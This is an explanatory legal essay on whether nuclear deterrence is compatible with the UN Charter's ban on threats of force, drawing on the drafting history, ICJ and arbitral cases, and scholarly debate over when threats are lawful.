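# The UN Charter's ban on threats of force and its coexistence with nuclear deterrence

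## What does the UN Charter say about threats, and what is nuclear deterrence?

The UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations, forbids member states to threaten one another with armed force. Nine members have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has any. Each bases its security on a standing threat to use these weapons. This practice, called nuclear deterrence, is meant to discourage an attack by making a nuclear response credible. International lawyers have argued for decades over whether deterrence breaks the Charter, falls under one of the Charter's exceptions, or lies in an unsettled area of law.

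### The rule and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter obliges all members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" in their international relations. It protects a state's "territorial integrity or political independence" and also bans force or threats "in any other manner inconsistent with the Purposes of the United Nations". The Charter does not define a threat, but because the article bans "the threat or use" of force, a state can break the rule without using force. Roscini (2007), in *Threats of armed force and contemporary international law*, reads the article as making a threat unlawful whether or not the state that makes it ever acts on it or gets what it wants.

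Self-defence is one of two grounds on which states recognise force as lawful. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defense if an armed attack occurs", where "collective" means that a state may also fight for another state that has been attacked. The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. Customary law, the unwritten law that develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, adds the limits of necessity and proportionality, so a defender may use force only if it is needed to meet the attack, and only as much as is needed. Nuclear-armed states rely heavily on Article 51, arguing that they promise to do after an attack only what the Charter would then allow. Whether that argument works depends on a rule that the International Court of Justice stated in 1996,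 under which a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful.

The other ground is a decision of the Security Council, the fifteen-member body with primary responsibility for international peace. Under Article 39 the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then impose sanctions under Article 41 or, if it thinks sanctions inadequate, take military action under Article 42. That action can include "demonstrations", meaning shows of force, so the Council may threaten force as well as use it. The drafters expected members to put troops at the Council's disposal by special agreement, but no member has ever concluded one. In practice the Council authorises willing states to act with their own forces.

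A "threat to the peace" under Article 39 differs from a "threat of force" under Article 2(4). The Security Council may find a threat to the peace where nobody has broken the law, and may decline to find one where a state has plainly threatened force. Roscini gives the example of Cyprus, which Turkey threatened to invade in December 1963, sending warships and aircraft off the island's northern coast. The Council called the situation merely "likely to threaten international peace and security". It found an actual threat in 1974, after Turkey had invaded.

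The Council can order sanctions or force only with nine votes, including those of all five permanent members: China, France, Russia (which took over the Soviet seat), the United Kingdom and the United States. Any of the five can therefore veto a decision by voting against it. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. All five have nuclear weapons, so each can veto any measure against its own nuclear threats.

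The UN's court is the International Court of Justice in The Hague. When two states that accept its jurisdiction bring it a dispute, its judgment binds them both. It can also give an advisory opinion, in which it answers a legal question from the General Assembly, the Security Council or another authorized UN body. Advisory opinions are not binding, but governments and lawyers treat them as weighty evidence of what the law is. The Court made its main pronouncement on nuclear threats in a 1996 advisory opinion.

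### Where the ban came from

Before 1945, threatening war was as lawful as waging it. *Threats of Force and International Law* (Kleczkowska, 2023) describes how governments regularly used threats as a tool of policy. In 1854 the American commodore Matthew Perry told a reluctant Japanese government that he would land with his men and stay until it met his country's requests, and Japan signed the Treaty of Kanagawa. A Hague Convention of 1907 required a state to warn its enemy before opening hostilities, and allowed that warning to be a threat of war in the form of an ultimatum.

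The one restraint on threats was that nineteenth-century law, according to Sturchler's *The Threat of Force in International Law* (2007), treated a threat in peacetime as a form of intervention, lawful only as a proportionate response to an earlier injury. This restraint meant little in practice, because a government could declare war whenever it liked, and the law of peacetime then no longer applied.

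The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War set up to keep the peace, had procedures for dealing with threats of war but did not make them unlawful. Article 11 of its Covenant made any war or threat of war "a matter of concern to the whole League", and any member could ask for a meeting of the League's Council. Other articles required members to take serious disputes to arbitration, to a court or to the Council, and to wait three months after the outcome before going to war. The Covenant did not outlaw war altogether either, since a state that had followed the procedure and waited could in some cases still fight. A 1924 treaty called the Geneva Protocol would have banned threats in a separate article, but Britain rejected it and it never came into force.

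In 1928 the parties to the Kellogg-Briand Pact renounced war "as an instrument of national policy". Neither of the pact's two substantive articles mentions threats. Some lawyers still read a ban on threats into it, as did the International Law Association, a scholarly body, at a 1934 conference in Budapest. But Kleczkowska points out that no state between the wars invoked the pact to call a threat illegal. That is stronger evidence of what states had agreed to than the scholars' reading.

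The wording of Article 2(4) originated in Washington. In the Atlantic Charter of August 1941, reprinted in a United Nations yearbook, Roosevelt and Churchill had already called for the disarmament of nations that "threaten, or may threaten, aggression". In December 1943 a State Department group finished a plan for a new world organisation and sent it to the White House with a *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt*, published by the Office of the Historian. The first duty of a member state listed in an annex is to refrain from "use of force or threat to use force" in relations with other states. The only exception is for taking part in enforcement by the organisation's council; the self-defence clause that became Article 51 came later. Roosevelt initialled the memorandum "OK FDR" in February 1944.

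The American plan had a stricter voting rule than the final Charter. It would have disregarded the vote of any council member directly involved in a dispute, including a great power, on both settlement and enforcement. Under that rule, a permanent member could not have vetoed action against its own threats.

The great powers then negotiated at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, from August to October 1944. Their proposals, which Teaching American History reprints as *Dumbarton Oaks* (1944), already contain the ban on the threat or use of force, though without the words about territorial integrity and political independence. The San Francisco conference added those words in the spring of 1945, on Australia's proposal. Sturchler credits the State Department with the wording of Article 2(4), which is correct for the core ban but not for the words added at San Francisco.

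The League of Nations Covenant referred to "war", and governments had learned to fight without using the word. A state could send its army across a border, decline to call the result a war, and claim that the Covenant did not apply. According to Sturchler, the Charter's drafters chose "threat" and "force" to close this loophole, and meant the two terms to describe a single wrong.

In Article 2(4), "force" means armed force. At the 1945 San Francisco conference, Brazil proposed an amendment that would also have banned "the threat or use of economic measures" at odds with the UN's purposes, but the conference rejected it. A few writers still argue that the article covers a grave enough economic threat. Roscini takes the rejection as strong evidence against them, and it is hard to see how states could have agreed to a ban they had just voted down.

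Delegates signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, before anyone had exploded a nuclear weapon. The United States carried out the first nuclear test, in New Mexico, on 16 July. It ratified the Charter on 8 August, two days after it bombed Hiroshima and one day before it bombed Nagasaki. The Office of the Historian's *Introductory note by the Editor* records that the Charter came into force on 24 October, when the five major powers and twenty-four other signatories had ratified it. The drafting history therefore cannot show whether the drafters of Article 2(4) would have made room for nuclear deterrence. But the other four permanent members also ratified the Charter after Hiroshima, so they accepted the duty not to threaten force when the bomb was no longer a secret.

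### Deterrence and compellence

Within a few years the United States and the Soviet Union were relying on the kind of threat they had agreed to give up. Sturchler attributes this partly to the memory of Munich in 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in the hope of peace, and partly to a Security Council paralysed by the Cold War. Nuclear weapons then raised the stakes, and reliance on threats, in Sturchler's words, "turned from a strategy of preference into one of survival".

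In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished threats by their purpose. A deterrent threat is meant to keep the other side from doing something. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make the other side do something or give something up. The standard example of deterrence is the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, in which each superpower kept weapons ready to answer an attack by the other and hoped never to fire them.

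A clear case of compellence comes from March 1939, when Emil Hácha, the president of what remained of Czechoslovakia, went to Berlin at Hitler's invitation. In Kleczkowska's account, drawn from the judgment of the Nuremberg tribunal, the Germans told Hácha that Bohemia and Moravia would escape destruction if he agreed at once to incorporate the Czechs into the Reich, and Hermann Göring threatened to destroy Prague from the air. Hácha signed, and German troops marched in on 15 March. This case shows why threats might deserve a ban of their own. Roscini quotes a member of the International Law Commission, the UN's panel of legal experts, who argued in 1950 that a threat can be more treacherous than an attack because the aggressor gets the same result without any risk.

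The two kinds of threat also work differently. A state that wants to deter says what the other side must not do and then waits, for years if necessary. The other side complies by doing nothing, which it can do without much embarrassment. A state that wants to compel has to set a deadline, and the target has to give way in public. This is one reason to expect deterrence to succeed more often. Another explanation, which Roscini takes from two American political scientists, is that many deterrent threats forbid things the target was never going to do, so peace at a border is weak evidence that the threat worked.

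Whether a threat is meant to deter or compel does not settle whether it is lawful. Roscini's example of a deterrent threat, a warning to a country not to resist an invasion, is plainly unlawful. Compellence can be lawful, as when the Security Council in November 1990 gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to comply with its demands, above all withdrawal from Kuwait, and authorised force if Iraq refused.

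Either kind of threat fails if the target does not believe it. Kleczkowska quotes a definition that calls a threat credible when carrying it out appears rational and the state making it is committed enough to risk a fight. The target can misjudge a threat's credibility. In 1962 India dismissed Chinese threats over their Himalayan border as a bluff, and on 20 October China attacked.

Credibility is harder to achieve with nuclear weapons. A government that carries out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power invites its own destruction, so its enemy has good reason to doubt that it would do so. The doubt is greater when the threat protects an ally, since an American president, for example, might have to risk New York to defend Paris. To be believed, nuclear-armed states keep submarines at sea that could fire back after a surprise attack, rehearse using their weapons, and publish doctrines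 on when they might use them. Because these measures are meant to convince an enemy that a state is ready to use nuclear weapons, they also make it harder for that state to argue in law that it is threatening nobody.

### Two bodies of law on force

Article 2(4) and its exceptions belong to *jus ad bellum*, the law on when a state may resort to force. Humanitarian law, or *jus in bello*, governs how a state may fight once an armed conflict exists. It forbids attacks on civilians, weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, and weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers. Its rules bind both sides equally, whoever started the war, so a state can commit war crimes while defending itself against an invasion, and an aggressor's army can, in principle, comply with humanitarian law.

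The law of self-defence and humanitarian law use the word proportionality differently. In self-defence, it limits the whole response to what is needed to meet the attack. In humanitarian law, the test is whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and it applies to each attack separately.

A lawful use of nuclear weapons has to satisfy both the UN Charter's rules on force and humanitarian law, and a strike can comply with one while violating the other. A country on the point of conquest that destroys an enemy city may have a good claim of self-defence and still violate humanitarian law because of the civilians it kills. A state that fires a small nuclear weapon, unprovoked, at a warship far out at sea might kill no civilians and still commit aggression. A government that defends its deterrent by citing Article 51's right of self-defence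 therefore still has to answer the objections under humanitarian law.

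## What counts as a threat of force?

Article 2(4) bans threats of force but does not define them, and neither does any later treaty. The International Law Commission worked on a definition, with long breaks, between 1951 and 1995, as part of a planned code of international crimes. Its 1991 draft covered declarations, communications, demonstrations of force and any other measures that would give a government "good reason" to believe that another state was seriously contemplating aggression against it. In 1995 the Commission dropped the crime of threatening aggression from the code as too vague. Lawyers have only that draft, a few scholarly definitions and a handful of cases to work from.

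### The elements of a threat

Most definitions go back to the British lawyer Ian Brownlie, who in 1963 described a threat as a government's promise, "express or implied", to resort to force if another state did not accept its demands. Later writers kept the idea of a promise but disagreed about the other elements. Roscini defines a threat as an explicit or implicit promise of a future and unlawful use of armed force, which the state making it can choose to carry out or withhold. That last condition excludes warnings about another state's plans. If state A learns that B is about to attack C and tells C, A has threatened nobody. In *'All Options Are on the Table'*, a paper on nuclear threats, Hood and Cormier (2026) require a credible promise to use force, communicated to a specific target. Sturchler and Kleczkowska do not use a fixed definition. Sturchler looks for credibility and an existing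 dispute, while Kleczkowska examines the form, intent, credibility and aim of incidents that governments themselves have called threats.

One difference is mostly a matter of wording. Roscini defines a threat as unlawful, so a state that promises to defend itself gives a warning, not a threat. Hood and Cormier would call the same promise a lawful threat. Their usage is easier to work with because it lets one ask whether a signal is a threat before asking whether it is lawful.

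States can threaten in speech, in writing or by moving their forces. Kleczkowska finds little support for the Central African Republic's argument, once made at the UN, that words count only when physical acts back them up. The words need not mention force. In 1962 Pakistan complained to the Security Council about an Indian government pamphlet on Kashmir that said there was "a limit to patience and tolerance". Pakistan asked what could be a clearer threat.

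Governments often say that they have not ruled anything out, or that they will use every tool they have. Roscini thinks such phrases can amount to a threat, especially if officials keep repeating them. Libya made this argument at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in its dispute with Britain and the United States over the Lockerbie airliner bombing. Brownlie, by then Libya's counsel, argued that a statement that force may be used if necessary is "in fact, and in law, a threat of force". Britain answered that ambiguous public remarks could not prove such a serious charge, and the United States said that it had not decided on any option. The Court never ruled on the point.

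A threat must also reach its target, because a state cannot give in to a threat it does not know about. Roscini therefore treats secret military exercises as possible preparation for aggression, which is a separate wrong. The target must also be identifiable. Hood and Cormier hold that Article 2(4) does not cover a general threat to the world at large, and Roscini says a threat in a law or policy document must be precise about its target. This requirement comes from lawyers' interpretation, since the article itself refers only to "any state".

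In practice, the definitions differ most on credibility. Hood and Cormier set a low bar. The state must be able to carry out the threat and must have shown some intention or commitment to do so, but nobody has to prove that it would. Evidence of commitment can include past behaviour and public support for the use of force. Kleczkowska adds preparations on the ground, the backing of other countries and, where the constitution requires it, a vote of the legislature. She also accepts that furious language from a weak and distant country with a peaceful record may be merely rude, not a threat.

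Sturchler sets a higher standard. His definition of credibility, which Kleczkowska quotes, requires that carrying out the threat appear rational. The two standards will usually give the same answer for conventional threats, but they may not for nuclear ones. If carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power would be suicidal, it hardly appears rational, and a lawyer could argue from Sturchler's wording that there was no credible threat. No government that relies on deterrence could make that argument in public without undermining its own deterrent. The lower standard avoids this problem and also fits the Commission's draft better, since a government can have good reason to fear an attack even if carrying it out would be irrational.

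Legal writers disagree about whether a threat must come with a demand. Brownlie thought it must, and a 1989 commentary by the International Law Commission describes acts meant to make a state believe that force will follow "if certain demands are not met". Roscini disagrees, and gives the example of a delirious dictator who announces that he will annihilate a neighbour without offering it a way out. Kleczkowska imagines a heavily armed president with a history of attacking weaker countries who tells a small neighbour on television, "We will attack you." It would be odd if this broadcast were lawful but became unlawful when the president added "unless you give us the province". Article 2(4) mentions no demand, and Hood and Cormier do not list one. In practice nearly every threat includes a demand, because governments make threats to get something, and the demand is often the best evidence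 of what a troop movement is for.

Roscini and Kleczkowska differ on whose view should determine whether an act is a threat. Roscini looks to the intentions of the state making the threat, so the same naval exercise may be preparation for an attack, a threat or routine, depending on whether the government intends to invade, frighten or do neither. Kleczkowska gives more weight to the target, which has to work out the other side's intentions from its words and conduct, and she accepts that one government may see a grave threat where another sees only unfriendliness. Neither approach works alone, because intentions are easy to deny and a nervous government may see threats everywhere. Relying only on the target's perception can also miss threats. India took China's warnings for a bluff in 1962, but it would be strange to conclude that China had therefore made no threat. The International Law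 Commission asked for objective signs that an impartial third party could verify. This is the most workable test available, but it depends on having an impartial third party to verify the signs.

### Three cases and a fact-finding report

The ICJ's first contested case concerned the strait between Corfu and Albania. On 15 May 1946 an Albanian battery fired at two British cruisers for twelve minutes and missed. Albania said foreign ships needed its permission to use the strait. Britain insisted on innocent passage, the right of ships to sail peacefully through such straits, and warned in August that its ships would return any further fire. In September the Admiralty told its Mediterranean commander that the government wanted to know whether the Albanians had "learnt to behave themselves". On 22 October two cruisers and two destroyers went through in single file, with their crews at action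 stations but their guns unloaded and in the normal position. Both destroyers struck mines, and sailors died.

The ICJ's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* held Albania responsible for the explosions, but it also addressed Albania's complaint that the British warships had come to intimidate it. The Court largely agreed about the motive, concluding that Britain must have meant both to test Albania's attitude and to "demonstrate such force that she would abstain from firing again". It nevertheless found, by fourteen votes to two, that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty. The Court reasoned that Britain was asserting a right Albania had unlawfully denied, and that having the crews ready was not unreasonable after the shelling in May.

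Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel for mines against Albania's express wishes, with an aircraft carrier and other warships standing by. The Court ruled that this operation did violate Albanian sovereignty. It rejected Britain's defence that it was securing evidence, and described the supposed right of intervention as "the manifestation of a policy of force". But it did not regard the covering fleet as a demonstration of force "for the purpose of exercising political pressure on Albania", because British ships had twice run into serious trouble there. Lawyers often quote the phrase about political pressure as a test for threats by conduct. Roscini applies it to the October passage, but the Court used it only about the minesweeping, and had said something close to the opposite about October.

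The October passage has every element of a threat. Britain signaled through its conduct to one government, Albania, which could see the ships from the shore. It demanded that Albania stop shooting and had the guns to back up the demand. Yet the Court ruled for Britain on this point. It applied the law of sovereignty and innocent passage rather than Article 2(4), so it did not rule on what counts as a threat. The most natural lesson is the narrow one that a state may show force to protect a right it already has, at least when it threatens only to shoot back.

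Nicaragua's case against the United States tested the ban more directly. In the 1980s the United States armed the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and held military exercises near the Nicaraguan border. Nicaragua argued that the exercises were a threat. According to Roscini, it said they belonged to a "general and sustained policy of force" meant to make it accept American political demands. It also said American officials had acknowledged that the exercises were part of a programme of "perception management".

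The ICJ dealt with this claim in a single sentence of its 1986 judgment. It was "not satisfied" that the manoeuvres, "in the circumstances in which they were held", broke the ban on threats, but it did not say which circumstances it meant. An American reservation prevented the Court from applying the Charter itself, so it relied on customary law, which contains the same principle.

The finding is hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment, which held that the United States had unlawfully used force by laying mines in Nicaraguan waters and attacking ports, oil installations and a naval base. On any of the scholarly tests, those attacks should have made exercises at the border a more credible threat. The judges may have thought the point badly argued, since they wrote that Nicaragua had "made some suggestion" of a threat. Because the Court gave no reasons for its finding, the case is weak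 authority for the idea that manoeuvres are harmless.

Writers sometimes also cite a passage from the same judgment in which the Court said that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted it. That passage concerned Nicaragua's army, which the United States had called excessive, not the American exercises. It supports the view that building up an arsenal is not in itself unlawful, but it does not settle what a state may signal with that arsenal.

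In the third case the judges did find a threat, although it involved much less military hardware. Guyana had licensed a Canadian company, CGX, to explore for oil in waters that Suriname also claimed. Shortly after midnight one night in June 2000, two Surinamese patrol boats approached the company's rig, the C.E. Thornton, and turned their searchlights on it. A naval officer, Major Jones, radioed the crew to leave within twelve hours or "the consequences" would be theirs. When they said they needed time to get under way, he gave them twenty-four. The people in charge of the rig decided they had no choice and left.

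Guyana took the dispute to an arbitral tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Jones testified that he would "definitely not have used force", that he had no instructions to do so and that he lacked suitable weapons. The captains of both boats also said they had no instructions on using force. The rig supervisor, who had spent more than forty years in the marine and oil industry, testified that he understood the order to mean that the gunboats' crews would feel free to use armed force. In its 2007 award, *Guyana/Suriname*, the tribunal held that Jones had made "an explicit threat that force might be used".

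Suriname argued that this was ordinary law enforcement, like its actions against unlicensed fishing boats. The tribunal accepted that a state may use force to enforce its laws at sea if the force is unavoidable, reasonable and necessary. But, relying mainly on the witnesses from the rig, it thought that the events of that night "seemed more akin to a threat of military action". Suriname argued as a fallback that it had taken a lawful countermeasure, a normally illegal step that a state may take in response to another state's breach of international law. The tribunal rejected this argument because countermeasures may not involve the threat or use of force, and because Suriname could have gone to a tribunal instead.

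The tribunal agreed with Guyana but rejected its claim for compensation because Guyana had not proved its losses. That refusal therefore leaves open whether a threat can cause damage for which a state must pay. The tribunal also refused to order Suriname to make no further threats, reasoning that the award gave Guyana undisputed title to the area, which sufficiently addressed the injury. Some lawyers doubt that the tribunal should have ruled on the Charter. International Law Observer's *Guyana Suriname arbitration under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention* criticises the tribunal for confusing the law it could consult with the claims it had power to decide.

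If the award is right, some of the supposed elements of a threat matter less than the definitions suggest. The tribunal found a threat even though Jones denied intending to use force and said he had no means to do so, which is hard to reconcile with Roscini's emphasis on intent. The threat's credibility depended on how the situation appeared to those on the rig. Jones also spoke to a private crew, not to Guyana's government, yet the tribunal treated his order as a breach of the Charter.

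The lawfulness of what each state was ready to do seems to have mattered more than the size of its display. In Corfu, four British warships at action stations were acceptable, probably because Britain had a right to use the channel and was ready to fire only if fired upon. Suriname's two patrol boats with a radio were unacceptable, probably because Suriname was evicting a rig from waters that turned out to be Guyana's.

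The fullest test for threats by conduct comes from a European Union fact-finding mission, which was not a court. The EU set it up after the August 2008 war between Georgia and Russia, and it reported in September 2009. Its test of credibility was close to Sturchler's formula. It also listed signs that a military exercise or deployment is a threat: the activity is unusual, suspiciously timed, growing in scale and intensity, close to the other state, set up like a real clash and easy to connect with a political message. Where these signs are present, the mission said, "hostile intent is considered present".

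Under the mission's test, intent follows from what an outsider can observe, so there is no need to prove what a minister was thinking. The test is also stricter than the ICJ's approach has been. Exercises near Nicaragua's border, held as part of an announced policy of pressure, would meet several of the mission's conditions, as would warships passing close to the Albanian coast with their crews at action stations. However, the mission's report is not legally binding, and the ICJ has not adopted its list of conditions.

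### Russia's build-up around Ukraine

In late 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine on a scale that was hard to explain as training. It denied that it planned to invade, but did so on 24 February 2022. Before the invasion, its UN representative maintained that a country's deployment of forces on its own territory is its sovereign business and threatens no one. China took the same view. Western governments and the European Parliament objected to the build-up, and the Parliament talked of sanctions, but no state contested the legal claim.

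The claim was weaker than the silence suggests. Iraq was also on its own territory when it moved tanks and artillery towards Kuwait in October 1994, yet several members of the Security Council called the deployment a threat. According to Roscini, Britain argued that Iraq's record of aggression meant nobody could treat it as a purely internal affair. The Council, including Russia and China, unanimously condemned the deployment. Russia also had a record of aggression in 2021, having seized Crimea in 2014.

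The build-up easily qualifies as a threat under the Georgia mission's list. It was large, unusual and close to the border, and Russia supplied the political message in December 2021 by publishing draft treaties that would have kept Ukraine out of NATO. Russia's denial that it planned to attack makes the case harder. When Guinea complained in 1971 that Portugal was threatening to attack it, Portugal denied preparing an invasion, and Roscini concluded that Portugal's actions were preparation for aggression and not a threat. By that reasoning, Russia could mass an army, demand concessions and deny any plan to attack without violating the ban on threats. But a denial that nobody believes does not reduce the pressure on the target.

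Scholars have recently tried to close this gap by treating a threat as communication and the use of force as action. On this approach, an implicit threat is a military message meant to make someone act, refrain from acting or put up with something. It must have an identifiable sender and addressee, and must point to a future use of force that is credible, serious and reasonably close. The target must also perceive the threat, but a denial by either side is not conclusive, because an impartial observer could check the perception against the facts. Troops arriving at a border can meet this test, but an old base, a military parade or a larger defence budget normally cannot. Hood and Cormier, by contrast, write that an implicit threat may emerge from changes to military budgets, among other things.

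The proposal would probably have identified the build-up of 2021 as a threat. Its weak point is who would do the checking. Its supporters would like the Security Council to do it, but Russia has a veto there. Third states with their own intelligence can do some of the checking, as the United States did that winter when it warned publicly of an invasion, but they are seldom impartial.

### Threats without an occasion

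Unlike these incidents, which each had a date and a place, a nuclear deterrent lasts for decades and is often not addressed to anyone by name. Hood and Cormier think most deterrence policies fall outside Article 2(4) because their promises to use nuclear weapons, though credible, are made to the world at large. They allow an exception for a policy developed in response to a particular state.

A threat should not fall outside the ban merely because it is permanent. Greece told the Security Council in 1967 that Cyprus had been living under the threat of a Turkish invasion since 1963, and in 1989 Panama complained of a "permanent threat" of force by the United States. Legislation can also contain a permanent threat. China's 2005 law on Taiwan, which has no expiry date, provides for "non-peaceful means" if the island secedes. Roscini discusses it as an example of a threat made by statute, and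 several governments criticised it. A Swedish ordinance of 1983, equally permanent, threatened force against foreign submarines found submerged in Sweden's waters, apparently without drawing any protest. It named no country, but the Soviet Union almost certainly understood that the threat applied to its submarines.

Lawyers also disagree about how imminent the threatened force must be. Roscini sees no need for imminence. The recent work on implicit threats requires some, on the ground that a remote danger does not influence a government's decisions today, so it excludes dormant nuclear arsenals. But a deterrent is meant to influence decisions today, since states maintain it so that other governments will take it into account whenever they consider an attack.

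The requirement of a specific target is therefore the stronger defence of a general nuclear posture, but its strength varies by country. A doctrine may name no enemy even though everyone knows which state it is meant to deter. Pakistan's arsenal is obviously meant to deter India, and for most of its history Britain's has been meant to deter the Soviet Union and then Russia. No decided case shows whether judges would look past a doctrine's general wording to the state it is plainly meant to deter. The ICJ had a chance to settle the point in its 1996 advisory opinion, after governments argued before it in 1995 about whether merely possessing nuclear weapons is a threat.

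## When is a threat of force lawful?

A country that warns its neighbour that it will fight back if invaded is threatening force, but most lawyers think the threat is lawful. They rely on the ICJ's 1996 rule that the lawfulness of a threat depends on whether using the threatened force would be lawful. Lawyers disagree about how to apply this rule before anyone has attacked, which is when governments make almost all their deterrent threats.

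### The linkage rule

A state's declared readiness to use force is lawful only if that use of force would be "in conformity with the Charter", according to paragraph 47 of the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The Court was considering states that let others know they have weapons ready for self-defence. It said that whether such a signal is a threat under Article 2(4) "depends upon various factors", but discussed only one, whether the force the state has in mind would be lawful. If using force "in a given case is illegal – for whatever reason", the Court held, "the threat to use such force will likewise be illegal".

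The Court said, for example, that it would be unlawful to threaten force to take territory from another state or to make that state follow or abandon "certain political or economic paths". The Court also noted that no state in the proceedings, whether or not it defended nuclear deterrence, had claimed a right to threaten force that it would be illegal to use.

This linkage rule predates 1996. *The Threat of Force as an Action in Self-Defense Under International Law* (Green and Grimal, 2011) traces it to Brownlie's 1963 book on the use of force. Brownlie wrote that if a government promises to use force where "no justification for the use of force exists", then "the threat is itself illegal". Most later writers agree. *Prohibition of Threats of Force* (Kleczkowska, 2023) reports that governments on both sides of the nuclear argument also agreed, including Britain, France and the United States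 on one side and Malaysia and Nauru on the other.

Under the Court's wording, a threat is unlawful if the force threatened would be unlawful. This does not mean that a threat of lawful force is always lawful. Green and Grimal take the rule to mean that too, so that a state may threaten any force it may lawfully use. Their reading is natural, but it goes further than the Court's words, and the difference matters for some of the objections to the rule.

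### Three threats

Applying the rule requires asking what force the state is threatening, what event would trigger it, and whether the force would be lawful after that event.

A state might tell its neighbour, "cede the province or we bomb". Refusing to give up land is not an armed attack, so the bombing could not be self-defence. Unless the Security Council had authorised it, the bombing would be unlawful, and so is the threat. This is true even if the threatening state has the better legal claim to the province. In a 1970 declaration, which Green and Grimal quote, the General Assembly said that states must never use force or threats "as a means of settling international issues". Threatening a smaller bombardment would also be unlawful, because no amount of force is lawful in these circumstances.

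Peters applies the same reasoning to Russia in *Russia's Threat to Ukraine a Violation of International Law*. Russia complained that NATO's eastward expansion threatened it, so Peters asks whether Russia could invoke self-defence, and concludes that Russia's military activities were threats contrary to the Charter. This is correct because a neighbour's wish to join an alliance is not an armed attack.

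A state that warns "If you invade, we will repel you" is threatening force that Article 51 would allow once the invasion had begun. An invasion is the clearest kind of armed attack, and the state is threatening only the force needed to drive the invader out. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, calls a declaration of this sort "a legitimate warning and reminder".

This threat is lawful only if the trigger really is an armed attack. If a state has annexed part of its neighbour and promises to repel any "invasion" of it, it may be threatening the territory's rightful owner. The wording of a threat can also be too broad. After North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong Island in 2010, South Korea's incoming defence minister said that aircraft would attack the North if it "provokes again". Green and Grimal treat this as a purely defensive threat, which is a fair reading after a bombardment.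 But many provocations fall far short of an armed attack, and bombing in response to one would be unlawful.

The third threat is "if you cross the border, we will destroy your cities". A border crossing may not amount to an armed attack. An army's crossing does, but a patrol that strays over and exchanges fire may have caused only what the ICJ, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, called a "mere frontier incident". Under that judgment, a frontier incident does not entitle the victim to use force in self-defence.

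A threat to destroy an invader's cities is almost certainly unlawful, even if it would be carried out only after a full invasion, because of the force threatened. A defender may use the force needed to stop and reverse the attack, which normally means fighting the invading army. Destroying cities far behind that army would be revenge, or an attempt to break the enemy's will by killing civilians. It would also violate humanitarian law, which the International Court of Justice has confirmed applies even to states defending themselves.

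But if destroying a city were the only way to stop the invasion, the main objection would come from humanitarian law, because the Court declined to say that proportionality rules out nuclear weapons in every case of self-defence. Lawyers disagree about whether threatening to break humanitarian law violates Article 2(4). The Court's phrase "for whatever reason" suggests that it does, but the requirement of "conformity with the Charter" could mean that only threats to break the Charter's own rules violate the article.

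*Threatening to Use Force Illegally*, a legal article on nuclear deterrence, argues more narrowly that Article 2(4) does not generally forbid threats to break humanitarian law. But states that have joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions or their 1977 First Protocol have promised to ensure respect for those treaties, and the article argues that they break that promise if they threaten blatant violations. Humanitarian law also has a few rules about threats. Hood and Cormier identify two that apply in wars between states: a ban on threatening that there will be no survivors, and a ban on threats of violence whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians. A wartime threat to destroy cities could easily break the second ban.

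### Threats made before an attack

The warning "if you invade, we will repel you" is lawful only if a state may rely on a right of self-defence that it does not yet have. Kleczkowska thinks it may not, because a threat is legal only when the grounds for using force "have already materialised". Since Article 51 requires an armed attack, a state may threaten defensive force only after one has occurred. She applies the same rule to the other exception, so no state may threaten an intervention until the Security Council has authorised it.

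On this view, threats still have a use, but only after an attack and before the victim responds with force. Kleczkowska wants the victim to threaten the attacker first and to fight only if that fails. Britain did roughly this in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. It sent a fleet and threatened to drive out the Argentine troops if they did not withdraw. According to Green and Grimal, other states hardly objected.

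Hood and Cormier allow a threat much earlier. In their view, a state may threaten force in peacetime if it makes clear that it would act only after an armed attack or when one was imminent, and if the force would then be necessary and proportionate. They ask whether the force would be lawful when used, not when threatened.

The wording of the 1996 opinion favours Hood and Cormier. The Court said that the lawfulness of signalling an intention to use force "if certain events occur" depends on various factors. If the judges had thought that no state may threaten defensive force before an attack, they could have called all such signals unlawful. The European Union's mission on the Georgian war accepted that Article 51, taken at face value, seems to allow no threat before an attack is under way, but thought it "makes sense" to permit a threat narrowly designed to deter an attack.

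Kleczkowska's reading has the advantage of drawing a clear line. If a state may threaten force in advance, any government can add "if you attack us" to an intimidating show of force and call it defence. But her reading also makes it unlawful for a small country to tell a large neighbour that it will fight if invaded, and it is hard to see whom that protects. Governments regularly give such warnings, and other states seldom accuse them of breaking the Charter.

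Green and Grimal instead treat the threat itself as an act of self-defence. They concede that governments do not describe their threats this way. In 2007, for example, Iran said that it would defend itself if the United States launched air strikes, but did not claim that saying so was self-defence. Because an act of self-defence has to respond to something the other side has done, Green and Grimal consider six possible provocations. In their view, a state may respond with a threat if it has suffered an armed attack or a smaller use of force, such as a border skirmish, or if it faces an imminent armed attack. They are unsure about an imminent but minor use of force, and would allow at most a threat that takes effect only if the other side strikes. They reject threats made in response to a distant danger, whether grave or minor, because the state has time to try something lawful first.

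Green and Grimal are stricter than Hood and Cormier about when a state may threaten force, but more permissive about what it may threaten. They think a country whose border guards have been shot at may threaten a military response, even though a frontier incident would not entitle it to carry one out. They also think a state under large-scale conventional attack could threaten to use a nuclear weapon if nothing else was likely to stop the attacker, even though using it would probably be disproportionate. They reason that a threat, even of nuclear devastation, does less harm than an attack, so a threat's proportionality should depend on what is needed to deter.

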